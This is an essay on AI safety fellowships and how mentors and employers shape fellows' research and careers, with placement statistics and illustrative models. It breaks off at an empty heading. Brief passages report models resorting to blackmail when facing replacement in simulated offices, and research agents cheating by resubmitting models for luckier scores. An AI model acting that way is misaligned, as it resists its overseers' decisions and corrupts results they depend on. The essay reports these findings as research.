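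Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have an alignment fellowship like these, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) mentions Google and Google DeepMind when describing how AI developers support outside research through fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships. Many newcomers who want to work with Google DeepMind's alignment researchers can do so through MATS. Besides Nanda, Kidd named Erik Jenner, David Lindner and Victoria Krakovna as mentors from the company. Unlike Anthropic's mentors in their own program, these mentors need approval from MATS's committee and have to compete with nonprofits for fellows.

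### Expertise, deadlines and confidentiality

A mentor can affect a fellow's topic without wanting to, for example because every mentor's expertise is limited. Someone who has spent ten years training neural networks may be unable to tell a promising proof from a hopeless one, and pretending otherwise wouldn't help the fellow. An agent foundations researcher may have the same trouble judging a fellow's proposal for a large experiment.

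Employers affect what their staff become experts in. A researcher who joins a frontier company will probably get better at the work described in "Which alignment research AI companies do and why" and may get worse at other things. Every mentor is limited by their expertise, but when a company has shaped that expertise, its preferences can also influence a fellowship years after the mentor took the job.

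Everyone in a program has a deadline, whoever employs their mentor. The autumn 2026 cohort at MATS has ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. Anthropic's fellows have four months, and OpenAI's have a little under five. An experimenter whose idea fails in the third week can usually change the model or the data and try again, while a theorist who gets stuck that week may still be stuck in the tenth. Kidd says almost nobody at MATS is limited by computing power, so experimenters there rarely have to wait for it.

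A fellow can still do theory in ten weeks, such as proving a special case or finding a counterexample, and MATS has a track for it. Deadlines do more harm to projects that produce nothing useful until they are nearly complete. They would hurt work on ambitious interpretability about as much as work on a general theory of agency.

Extensions help, although about a quarter of fellows don't get one or don't want one. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS suggested adding optional milestones that match conference deadlines, while trying to preserve participants' independence. These milestones could help people finish their papers but could also discourage them from starting work that won't be ready for the next conference.

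Companies have more control over deadlines in their own programs than in outside programs such as MATS. When a company mentor at MATS suggests a ten-week project, the employer has little to do with it. But Anthropic chose to shorten its own fellowship, so it set the limit that leads a mentor there to suggest a four-month project. It could offer two years if it wanted more long-horizon work.

Confidentiality mainly affects mentors who work at companies, although mentors in government may have similar restrictions. Without internal access, a fellow can't study a company's private training data or test its unreleased safeguards. The mentor may also be unable to explain why an idea is promising if the reason is an unpublished result. The fellow then has to trust the mentor's judgment or choose a different idea.

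Restrictions on access to private models should, if anything, favor theory over experiments, because a theorist doesn't need a private model to prove a theorem. But they mostly change which experiments a fellow can do. A company employee might study a flaw in the company's newest model, while a fellow looks for a similar flaw in a smaller open model.

If a company must approve a paper before its staff can put their names on it, a mentor has a reason to avoid topics that might cause trouble. The fellowship announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI don't describe any such review, so it's unclear how often this happens. Anthropic does let fellows publish some embarrassing results. In one project, fellows put 16 models from several companies in simulated offices, where some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

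### An invented example

The people and projects in this example are invented. Ruth works at a frontier AI company and studies whether language models' answers reflect the models' uncertainty. Karim works at a small nonprofit and studies the mathematics of agency. Both apply to be mentors at MATS.

Four advisors give Ruth an average score of 7.5, and MATS accepts her. Karim gets a 9 from an advisor who works on agent foundations and a 6, a 6 and a 5 from three who don't. His average is 6.5, so he gets in only because MATS wants more diverse research. Ruth gets four places and Karim gets one.

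Ruth's applicants take the coding assessment, and she asks the best of them to run a small experiment. She chooses Ines, who has done similar work. Karim's applicants send him a research proposal instead. He chooses Paul, who wants to know when a group of agents counts as an agent itself.

Ruth offers Ines three projects, and Ines picks one that tests whether training an open model to give shorter answers makes it less likely to express uncertainty. Karim likes Paul's question but thinks the general version could take years, so he persuades Paul to start with two agents that share a goal. Both mentors influenced the work, but Ruth supplied the idea for Ines's project, while Karim narrowed a question Paul already had.

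In the third week, Ines discovers that her training has made the model worse at almost everything. She switches to another open model and has a clear result by the tenth week. Paul spends six weeks on a proof before he finds a counterexample to one of the definitions he was relying on. He writes it up, and it interests about thirty people. Ines has used only public models, but Ruth still has to ask whether her employer needs to approve the paper, while Karim can post Paul's note online as soon as it's finished.

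Suppose MATS had rejected Karim, and Paul had applied to Ruth instead. She finds his question interesting but can't check his proofs, so she suggests an experiment on whether two language models that work together behave like a single agent. Paul agrees. Ruth has steered him away from theory without meaning to, and an experimenter at a nonprofit would probably have suggested something similar. If Ruth used to write proofs like Paul's and gave them up because her team had no use for them, her employer also bears some responsibility.

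## How companies judge and hire former fellows

When a fellowship ends, the fellow has to find someone to pay for their next project. Employers' preferences help determine who stays in the field. They can also affect the programs, because fellows and the people who select them know roughly what employers want. MATS has done two interview studies of those preferences.

### The two MATS studies

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, reports on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024, each lasting from 30 minutes to two hours. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists and policy experts, and MATS promised them anonymity.

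MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 for an update on hiring in 2026. It chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and John Teichman alone did the interviews and analysis.

MATS used the first set of interviews to define three types of researcher. Iterators are strong experimenters who advance an existing agenda by running tests quickly and learning from each one. MATS's examples include Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Connectors create new agendas by linking theoretical ideas about AI risk to experiments, as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger have done. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

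| Employer or funder | First choice | Second choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | A founder who already supplies the ideas |
| Technical organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
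| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | A preference for established research directions |

### Why company teams wanted Iterators

Interviewees at frontier companies told yams and colleagues that their safety teams had many experiments they wanted to run, and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. An experienced Iterator could take one of these and finish it with little help, while someone with a new agenda might only add to the backlog. The companies also needed good programmers, because even a capable developer can get lost in a codebase as large as theirs.

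Fellows who run experiments can show many of these abilities in ten weeks. A hiring manager can read their code and see how they responded when a test failed. Iterators are also easier to compare. If two postdocs have had the same amount of time and produced work of similar quality, yams and colleagues suggested, the one with more papers or code contributions is the better Iterator. Most interviewees who discussed Connectors thought it took several experts weeks of conversation to recognize a good one. A theoretical fellow may be just as able, but the hiring manager has less evidence of it.

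Small nonprofits wanted Iterators too, and funders preferred proposals that built on a few promising directions over many speculative new ones. Academics rated Connectors more highly than the companies did, but they also wanted Iterators most. A fellow with an untested theoretical agenda would probably have struggled to find a job in 2024 even if no mentor had worked at a frontier company.

The three types don't correspond neatly to kinds of research. Most Connectors can run experiments, and some Iterators, including Olah, work on interpretability, much of which is long-horizon. A company can therefore prefer Iterators and still do long-horizon research, as long as it's experimental. Pure theorists have a harder time. In a footnote, yams and colleagues wrote that they saw few opportunities in theoretical research outside the "prosaic" approach, which assumes that advanced AI will resemble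 today's systems.

In response, MATS decided to admit more Iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. For Connectors, it decided to treat the program as more of a residency and avoid judging them too heavily on their short-term output. Employers' preferences can therefore affect who becomes a fellow before any mentor reads an application.

### How far to trust the interviews

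A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected to the ranking in a comment under the 2024 report, saying that the team considered managers its most important vacancy at the time and that one of its main papers would have been impossible without research engineers. One of the report's authors replied that each manager lets a team hire 5 to 10 more Iterators, so a team can need a manager more urgently but still need more Iterators than managers in total. Many interviewees had said something like "I want 50 more iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and 1-2 connectors."

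These numbers were figurative, and neither study measured how many people employers hired. MATS describes the newer study as a synthesis of impressions. The 2024 report doesn't say how many of the 31 interviewees worked at frontier companies, so its ranking for those companies could depend on a few people.

MATS is also an interested party, because it trains many of the candidates and gets mentors from some of the organizations that hire them. Interviewees may have described the people they want from MATS, who could differ from the people they would choose in an open search. MATS interviewed existing organizations, which have little need for Connectors who would rather start new ones. One reader compared asking them how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants.

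MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. When a reader asked about this in a comment on the newer report, MATS replied that the three types still seemed sound but that demand was starting to change.

### Why employers want a reference they trust

By late 2025, employers were telling MATS that they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors well, so even organizations with money to hire turned down promising people. They looked for candidates who could work with little supervision, and they needed to avoid bad hires.

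Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 reports. He said the main question for a fast-growing team is whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management.

Employers most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, followed by a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. MATS found that employers learned far more from these than from credentials, interviews or even publications. A reference is most useful when the reader knows how the writer judges people. Employers learned little from ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant."

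A fellowship can provide a better reference because the mentor spends months watching how a fellow chooses problems, handles failed experiments and explains results. If the mentor works at the company, the hiring manager can ask them directly. Some employers thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave little time for research.

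### An illustrative model of references

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how much the quality of a reference can matter. Suppose candidates' ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a company hires anyone whose ability it estimates at 62 or more.

The company sees a score that measures ability with some error. If the error is large, the company should assume that a high score is partly luck and keep its estimate close to the average. The formula is:

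estimate = 50 + (score − 50) × 100 / (100 + error²)

The 100 in the fraction is the variance of ability, or 10 squared. Suppose a candidate scores 70 on a CV, which measures ability with an error of 15. The weight on the score is 100/325, or about 0.31, so the company's estimate is 56.2 and it rejects the candidate. If the same candidate scores 70 under supervision, with an error of 5, the weight is 100/125, or 0.8, so the estimate is 66 and the company hires the candidate.

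A candidate judged only on a CV would need a score of 89 to reach the bar, and about 1.5% of candidates would score that high. A supervised candidate would need a score of only 65, which about 9% would reach.

Suppose that Ines and Paul, the invented fellows from the previous section, are equally able. Ruth, who works at the company, rates Ines at 70, so the company hires Ines. Karim has watched Paul just as closely and also rates him at 70, but the company doesn't know Karim, who might give everyone 70. If the company's uncertainty about how generously Karim grades has a standard deviation of 14, the total error is about 15 (the square root of 5² + 14²). The company's estimate of Paul's ability is then 56.2, the same as if it had seen only a CV, so it rejects him.

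If most of the mentors a company knows are experimenters, theoretical fellows will more often have references that the company can't interpret, even though nobody in this model prefers experiments to theory. A fellow who understands this has a reason to choose a well-connected mentor, and perhaps that mentor's subject, before the mentor has given any advice. Paul's problem depends on whether the company knows and trusts his mentor, so an experimenter with an unknown mentor would have it too.

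In the model, structured evaluations by mentors could help an unknown fellow. Some employers told MATS they would like every mentor to complete one, covering the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. If such evaluations reduced the company's uncertainty about Karim's grading from 14 to 6, the company would hire Paul.

Interviews could help too. If Paul scored 70 on his CV and then 70 in interviews with an error of 9, the combined estimate would be 62.5, just above the bar. This assumes the CV and interview errors are independent, meaning the interviewers don't just repeat the impression they got from the CV.

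In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) invited applications to Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The company reads applicants' CVs and short notes, then holds a screening interview, about four longer interviews and a final set of interviews to match people with teams. The process usually takes at least two months. None of these steps involves a reference, although the interviewers may well know an applicant's mentor. The team also encourages members who value outside research to advise people elsewhere, and says many of its alumni work on safety at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

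### Why a good reference may not be enough

A company may have no job to offer even someone it has worked with and liked. MATS found that some larger organizations could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits. Growth varies a lot between teams, though. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was growing threefold each year.

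Fellows are also at a disadvantage for jobs that put safety research into products. Engineers in these jobs have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it less accurate or worse at coding or following instructions. According to MATS, nobody can learn this outside a frontier company. Companies mostly fill the jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. A fellow who has spent months on open models has little relevant experience. Fellows with a specialty such as evaluations have a better chance of getting research jobs.

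Companies also advertise jobs that require experience many fellows don't have. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years in software development, machine learning engineering or research. The company's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026) requires five years of software development and three years of testing, maintaining or launching products. OpenAI wanted a "Senior Researcher" to attack its models and study why safeguards fail.

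In another advertisement, for research on the safety of AI agents, OpenAI asks for "strong executors with excellent judgment" and doesn't require experience in safety or alignment. A fellowship would help an applicant there mainly as evidence of research skill, and the applicant would compete with experienced engineers from the rest of the industry.

These limits weaken the link between doing research a company likes and getting a job there. A fellow can choose a topic the company likes, do excellent work and still not find a vacancy. Many fellows do get such jobs, as "Where fellows go to work and how much their mentors explain it" describes, but the number depends on company budgets as well as on what the fellows studied.

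### The expected demand for Connectors

Employers in the 2025 interviews still wanted Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. They expected AI to take over more of the daily work of running experiments, which would leave people to decide what was worth studying. They also expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years.

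Employers had already noticed that AI tools help senior engineers more than junior ones. A senior engineer can recognize and fix badly designed AI-generated code, while a junior engineer may accept it and leave someone else to rewrite it. If this continues, AI could make research teams more productive while making it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

Kidd, by contrast, told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected Amplifiers to be the most sought-after type within a year or two, because managing people and AI systems would become the main constraint. He acknowledged that this depended on how fast AI improved. He said "no one is hiring" Connectors, because anyone good at creating agendas is already well known and may well lead an organization.

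### Evidence from automated research

Anthropic has since tested how much of an Iterator's work AI can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 study, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program. The paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them and used the scores to decide what to try next. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

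For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the researchers paid the participants $150 an hour.

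The contest favored the agents, because the people had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at frontier companies might have had better ideas with more time and resources. But Iterators are valuable largely because they try many things and learn from each, and the agents did that very cheaply.

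This supports the prediction that companies will need fewer people to run routine experiments, but it doesn't clearly support the prediction about Connectors. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

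The agents' ideas were training methods for a problem that someone else had already defined, whereas a Connector's job is to find new problems and ways to study them, so this result doesn't show that a company also needs fewer people with ideas. The researchers had chosen the ten faults and the tests before the agents began, and those choices mattered because agents that worked toward a single test didn't find methods that carried over to others. Agents like these can't work on a fault that nobody has thought of, because it has no test. Anthropic also notes that some faults may be too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a test.

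Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) suggests that people can help research agents by pointing them in different directions. The task was to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. Nine agents closed 97%, at a total cost of about $18,000. When all the agents started without a suggested direction, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still did almost three times as well as the people. The suggestions were deliberately vague, so writing them didn't require exceptional skill as a theorist.

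Anthropic concluded that a large number of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Employers had told MATS that taste was among the abilities they expected to need more. Anthropic thought that making sure experiments are sound might become the harder task. The agents' best method produced no significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. In the August study, 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Someone has to catch such cheating, and an experienced Iterator may be better at it than a Connector.

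A company may also have plenty of ideas already. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the April experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers. Cheap experiments would help them work through those first, so new ideas would become scarce only later, and perhaps not within the two years that employers predicted.

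### What companies are advertising for

Companies' advertisements in 2026 don't yet show a turn toward Connectors. In *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which was online in January, Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research, and a preference for fast, collaborative projects over long solo ones. This is close to a description of an Iterator. Anthropic posted *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) on June 30 with the same requirements, but raised the salary range from $315,000–$340,000 to $350,000–$500,000.

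OpenAI also emphasizes getting things done in its job advertisements. For the *Researcher, Alignment Science* role, the team wants both publishable results and techniques that it can build into the company's models. The *Research Program Manager, Alignment* role is for an Amplifier, someone who turns large, vague questions into plans and keeps track of the work. The program manager vacancy fits Kidd's prediction a little better than the employers', but one vacancy isn't enough to show a trend.

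Google DeepMind's safety team is more open to conceptual thinkers. Farquhar and Shah say that it isn't looking for one type of person and that conceptual arguments about future AI often guide its work, more than they think is usual on company safety teams. Its researchers still have to be fairly skilled engineers. The team allows AI coding agents in every engineering interview, judges how productive applicants are with them, and expects most people who refuse to use them to fail.

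Advertisements are a poor way to measure demand for Connectors, because a company that wants a particular person to start a new agenda can approach them directly. The advertisements also came out before or shortly after the August study, so they can't show how companies responded to it. They do suggest that a fellow who applied in the summer of 2026 still needed to be good at experiments.

More demand for Connectors might not help theorists much, because companies would probably want people who can turn an idea into something that AI agents can test. A theorist could still become very useful to a company if, for example, their definition of deception led to a better test for it.

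## Where fellows go to work and how much their mentors explain it

Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows, and most MATS alumni work in AI safety. We'd expect this if mentors led fellows into their own organizations, but the fellows might have taken the same jobs even if they'd had different mentors. To tell whether mentors affected where fellows went, we'd need to know how often a company hires fellows whose mentors work elsewhere. Neither Anthropic nor MATS gives that number alongside its placement figures.

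| Group | Date | People counted | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni | 2024 | 72 | 46% | 78% doing alignment research |
| MATS extension participants | December 2024 | 18 | 50% | 61% working full time on AI safety |
| Anthropic fellows | January 2026 | Not given | Not applicable | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| MATS alumni | January 2026 | 446 | Not given | 80% working in AI safety |
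| Anthropic fellows | May 2026 | Not given | Not applicable | 25–50% received an offer |
| Anthropic fellows | October 2026 | Past cohorts, from a total of over 200 fellows | Not applicable | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

Anthropic knows which fellows it hired, so its figures don't depend on who answers a survey, whereas MATS has to find out what its alumni are doing.

### Anthropic's fellows

When Anthropic advertised the May and July 2026 cohorts of its safety fellowship, it said that over 40% of earlier fellows had "received a full-time offer". It used the same words to advertise the security fellowship it runs alongside. But in its announcement for the January 2027 cohort, it said that over 35% of past fellows had "subsequently joined" the company to work full time on AI safety.

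The two percentages measure different things. Some fellows presumably turned down their offers, and the later figure covers more cohorts, so Anthropic may not have become more selective. Business Today (2026) reported in May that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received offers. If this is a range across cohorts, the rate has varied a good deal.

Small cohorts would produce that kind of variation. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people in its pilot and hasn't given cohort sizes with its later percentages. In a cohort of 15, four offers would be 27% and seven would be 47%. The current figure is probably based on many more people. Among 200 fellows, 35% would be 70 people, more than a tenth of the estimated 600 full-time technical staff in the field. The true number could be lower because some of the 200 may still be in the program.

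Anthropic also chooses fellows who are likely to want a job there. In its advertisement for the 2026 cohorts, it sought people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". It also told applicants that strong performance might show they would fit in at the company, so the fellowship is partly a four-month job trial. People who apply on those terms have shown an interest in working at Anthropic before they meet a mentor.

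Nearly all the mentors in the program work at Anthropic, so there is no similar group of fellows with outside mentors for comparison. The best comparison might be with applicants whom Anthropic narrowly rejected. If 20% of them later joined the company, the fellowship would explain much less of the 35% than if none did.

A fellowship can have a high conversion rate without increasing the number of people who do research at companies. Suppose a company has 30 vacancies and fills 15 of them with former fellows. If it would otherwise have filled all 30 from ordinary applications, the fellowship changed who got the jobs but not how many people did the research.

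### MATS alumni

Of roughly 157 people, 72 responded to MATS's 2024 alumni survey. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning research to make AI systems more powerful.

The 78% figure is very uncertain because many alumni did not answer the survey. About 56 respondents were doing alignment research. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who did not answer were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. People who have left a field may be less inclined to answer questions about it, so the true share was probably below 78%.

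In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had found permanent jobs in AI safety, and that about 98% were employed in some capacity. He said the 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants. In the 2024 survey, independent researchers made up more than a third of the people doing alignment research. If that proportion still held, only about half of all alumni would work for a safety organization or a company's safety team. More recently, MATS reported that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security.

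Kidd didn't break the figures down by employer. An alumnus at OpenAI and one at the UK's AI Security Institute both count as working in AI safety, so the total could stay at 80% while people moved from nonprofits to companies, or the reverse.

MATS's numbers on capabilities work have changed too. In another early survey, 3.7% of alumni who responded said they worked on capabilities. MATS has since put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among its alumni at 8 to 1, compared with about 35 to 1 for jobs and internships in the 2024 survey. Only one person in the 2024 survey was in capabilities, so one more would have changed the ratio a lot. A job at a frontier company isn't always a job in alignment, and a mentor who helps a fellow get into the company may not determine which team the fellow joins.

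Christopher Clay, an independent researcher, came closer to a breakdown by employer in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyzed 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. When a reader asked how many worked at frontier companies, Clay estimated about 30, or 4.5%, but he had left out anyone explicitly on a safety team, the group that matters most to the claim about mentors. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who worked in AI safety, and he warned readers to treat the results as a rough guide. He listed the "Feeder Effect", meaning which fellowships lead to which companies, as a question the data could still help answer.

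Clay also found that 21.5% of the alumni had done more than one fellowship. Among MATS alumni, 15% had done another fellowship before MATS and 7% did one afterwards. If someone had a nonprofit mentor in one program and a company mentor in the next, their later job could be attributed to either mentor, so a study of mentors would need to follow people through all their programs.

### Fellows who didn't reach the companies

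About five months after its spring 2024 extension ended, MATS collected information from 18 of the 36 participants. Most fellows had aimed to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of one who had succeeded.

About a third of the 18 fellows were doing independent research, and four were working on PhDs. Three had no job, including at least one who had hoped to join a frontier company. One fellow had joined a frontier company in a technical role outside safety, and another had co-founded a safety organization, as planned.

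This group is small but still informative. If ten of the 18 had tried to join a frontier company with a 20% chance each, the probability that all ten would fail is about 11% (0.8^10), so bad luck would be a reasonable explanation. With a 35% chance each, the probability falls to about 1%. These fellows probably had a worse chance of a company job than Anthropic's fellows have had since.

Several things might explain that. Five months isn't long when an application can take two. Half of the participants didn't respond, and those who had just started a demanding job might have been less likely to. Only 11% of participants worked from Berkeley during the extension, with the rest in London or remote, and some worried about visas. Most of the 16 people who completed an earlier survey, near the end of the extension, worried about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering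 experience that companies asked for.

MATS didn't report separate results for fellows with company mentors and those with other mentors. If nearly all 18 had mentors at nonprofits, their failure to get jobs at the companies would fit the idea that a company mentor matters a great deal. If most had company mentors, it would suggest that a mentor's help often isn't enough.

The earlier survey does show that many fellows could still have changed direction. The median certainty about career plans was 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. At least 60% of fellows were unsure about questions such as whether to join a company's safety team or a newer organization, and which research agendas were most promising. Fellows with these doubts may well listen to a mentor, even after several months in a program.

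One former fellow told MATS that they had been hired "probably only … because of MATS". This is evidence that the program as a whole can affect a career, but it doesn't show how much the mentor contributed compared with the training, the paper or other people the fellow met.

### The comparison that would measure a mentor's effect

Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as her mentor. She published a paper on how to change a language model's behavior by altering its internal activity, and the paper won an award at a major conference. She then joined Anthropic, which now lists her as a possible mentor for its own fellows. Her path fits the claim, but someone who could write that paper might have joined Anthropic after working with almost any mentor.

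We can't observe the same person with two different mentors, so we have to compare groups. For a company C, the useful number is:

placement ratio = (chance that C hires a fellow whose mentor works at C) ÷ (chance that C hires a fellow whose mentor works elsewhere)

Suppose a program has 200 fellows, and 40 of them have mentors at company C. The company hires 10 of those 40 (25%) and 16 of the other 160 (10%). The placement ratio is 25% divided by 10%, or 2.5.

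If the two groups of fellows were otherwise alike, this would be good evidence that mentors affect hiring. Without the mentors, C would then have hired only four of the 40, so the mentors would be responsible for the other six hires.

But the groups may not be alike. Suppose 40 of the 200 fellows arrived with experience in C's kind of research and a strong wish to work there, and call these fellows "prepared". C hires 45% of prepared fellows and 5% of the rest, whoever their mentors are. The numbers could then look like this:

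| Fellows | Mentor | Number | Hired by C | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | At C | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Prepared | Elsewhere | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Others | At C | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Others | Elsewhere | 140 | 7 | 5% |

C still hires 10 of the 40 fellows who had mentors there and 16 of the other 160, so the placement ratio is 2.5 again. But in this version the mentors caused none of the hires. The ratio comes entirely from selection, because half of the fellows with mentors at C were prepared, compared with one in eight of the others.

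Real programs probably have some of both. To separate them, a researcher would need to record fellows' skills and goals before they met their mentors, then compare fellows who started out alike. MATS already collects some of this information when applicants submit their records and rank the streams.

Even a ratio that measured only the mentor's effect wouldn't show how the mentor influenced the fellow. A mentor could persuade a fellow that C is a good place to work, or write a reference letter for someone who already wanted to work there. Both change the fellow's career, but the letter needn't change what the fellow studies. If a company mentor helps an experimenter get a job at Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, for example, theoretical research loses no one. To learn whether theoretical research is losing people, a researcher would have to measure fellows' topics as well as their employers.

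### What applicants and fellows wanted

There is fairly good evidence that fellows' interests match their later work for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. In 2024, MATS compared the research interests of 1,331 applicants with those of 54 potential mentors, and interpretability was the most popular subject in both groups. It also made up 44% of fellows' research in the winter 2023–24 cohort, compared with 18% for evaluations and demonstrations and 17% for oversight and control.

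Many fellows also arrive with an education or career behind them. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median MATS fellow is 27 and that about 15% already have a PhD. People with that much experience may know fairly well what they like to do.

But a program's choice of mentors affects who applies, because people can see who the mentors are beforehand. Someone who wants to study international treaties has little reason to apply to a program with no mentor in that subject. Applicants' interests therefore partly reflect the program's earlier decisions about mentors.

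In planning for summer 2024, MATS also considered its own priorities and the available mentors, not just applicants' interests. It planned to reduce interpretability from 44% to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%, even though interpretability was still what applicants wanted most. Under that plan, some people who wanted to study interpretability would presumably have lost places to people who wanted to study oversight.

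MATS asked fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort which organizations they wanted at a career fair. The 23 who responded were most interested in Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their answers can be hard to interpret as career preferences, because MATS was deciding whom to invite and didn't ask whether fellows would rather join an organization or start one. It also forgot to include Microsoft. Because the respondents were already fellows, their answers could reflect what they had wanted before the program or what their mentors had told them.

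MATS thought the main reason was that most fellows in the cohort worked on agendas with world-leading teams at the companies. Fellows seemed to like the idea of working at a government institute or an evaluations organization, but preferred to continue their current research. Nanda, who acknowledged that he was biased as a Google DeepMind employee, made a similar argument. He thought fellows who wanted to continue in interpretability had good reason to consider Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, because there were few other places to do it. In his experience, fellows often want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS.

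If Nanda is right, a mentor could influence where a fellow goes to work without discussing careers. A fellow who picks up interpretability during the program and wants to continue will find many of the best teams at companies, even if the mentor works at a nonprofit. The placement ratio would not measure this effect because it compares mentors by employer, not by research topic.

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, replied that people probably both want to work at the companies because they find the research interesting and take up that research because they want to work there. He added that fellows' interests depend on which mentors and fellows MATS selects. The ERA fellowship, for example, planned for two-thirds of its fellows to work on governance.

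Wasil's argument makes it harder to separate the effects of selection and steering. Someone might take up model evaluations a year before applying to MATS because they hope to work at OpenAI. No mentor has steered them, but OpenAI's preferences have already affected what they study. A study that compared only similar fellows would count this person's choice as selection and so underestimate how much the company influences the field.

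However, MATS couldn't freely choose its mix of mentors. It approached seven governance researchers about the summer 2023 program, and only one was interested. For the two programs after winter 2023–24, it contacted 25 people and got seven more expressions of interest. Other governance fellowships were competing for the same people.

Pay could also draw fellows to companies, whoever their mentors are. Kidd estimated that a junior software engineer on a frontier company's safety team might earn around $350,000. He estimated that research scientists at FAR AI, a nonprofit, earned about $100,000 to $170,000, though he said this might have risen. He believed that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid over $300,000 for most roles.

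### Mentors' ratings of fellows' motivation

If fellows with company mentors care more about pay or prestige from the start, the companies will probably hire more of them even without any steering. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, which MATS described as its most empirical, mentors rated how strongly each fellow was motivated by reducing the risks from AI. The median rating was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows got at least 6. A 5 meant the fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

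MATS found this encouraging. A critic objected that many of the mentors had chosen to work at frontier companies themselves, so they weren't well placed to judge whether someone else wanted to do so for the wrong reasons. MATS responded by separating the ratings:

| | Company mentors | Other mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Fellows rated 6 or higher | 78% | 90% |

Of the fellows with ratings of 5 or lower, 63% had a company mentor, compared with 27% of those with higher ratings. MATS thought this was probably both because company mentors were stricter judges and because they had more fellows with low motivation. The critic found the second explanation much more likely and suspected that company mentors were, if anything, somewhat worse judges.

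The dispute is largely about three fellows and how strictly their mentors graded them. The percentages imply that about a third of the cohort had a company mentor. With about 60 fellows, around nine would have received a rating of 5 or lower, and about six of them had a company mentor. If company mentors had given low ratings at the same rate as other mentors, we would expect about three, not six.

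If several people who didn't know the mentors had rated each fellow before the program, MATS could have told whether low ratings came from strict grading or low motivation. Ratings before and after the program would also have shown whether motivation changed. The existing ratings are weak evidence for selection, and they don't rule out that some company mentors made their fellows less idealistic.

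The critic also argued that selection begins before anyone applies, because funders had increasingly supported research that companies could also do, which attracted people who would be comfortable working at a company. That could affect fellows with nonprofit mentors equally, so it might raise the number of company hires without changing the placement ratio.

### Studies of supervisors in other fields

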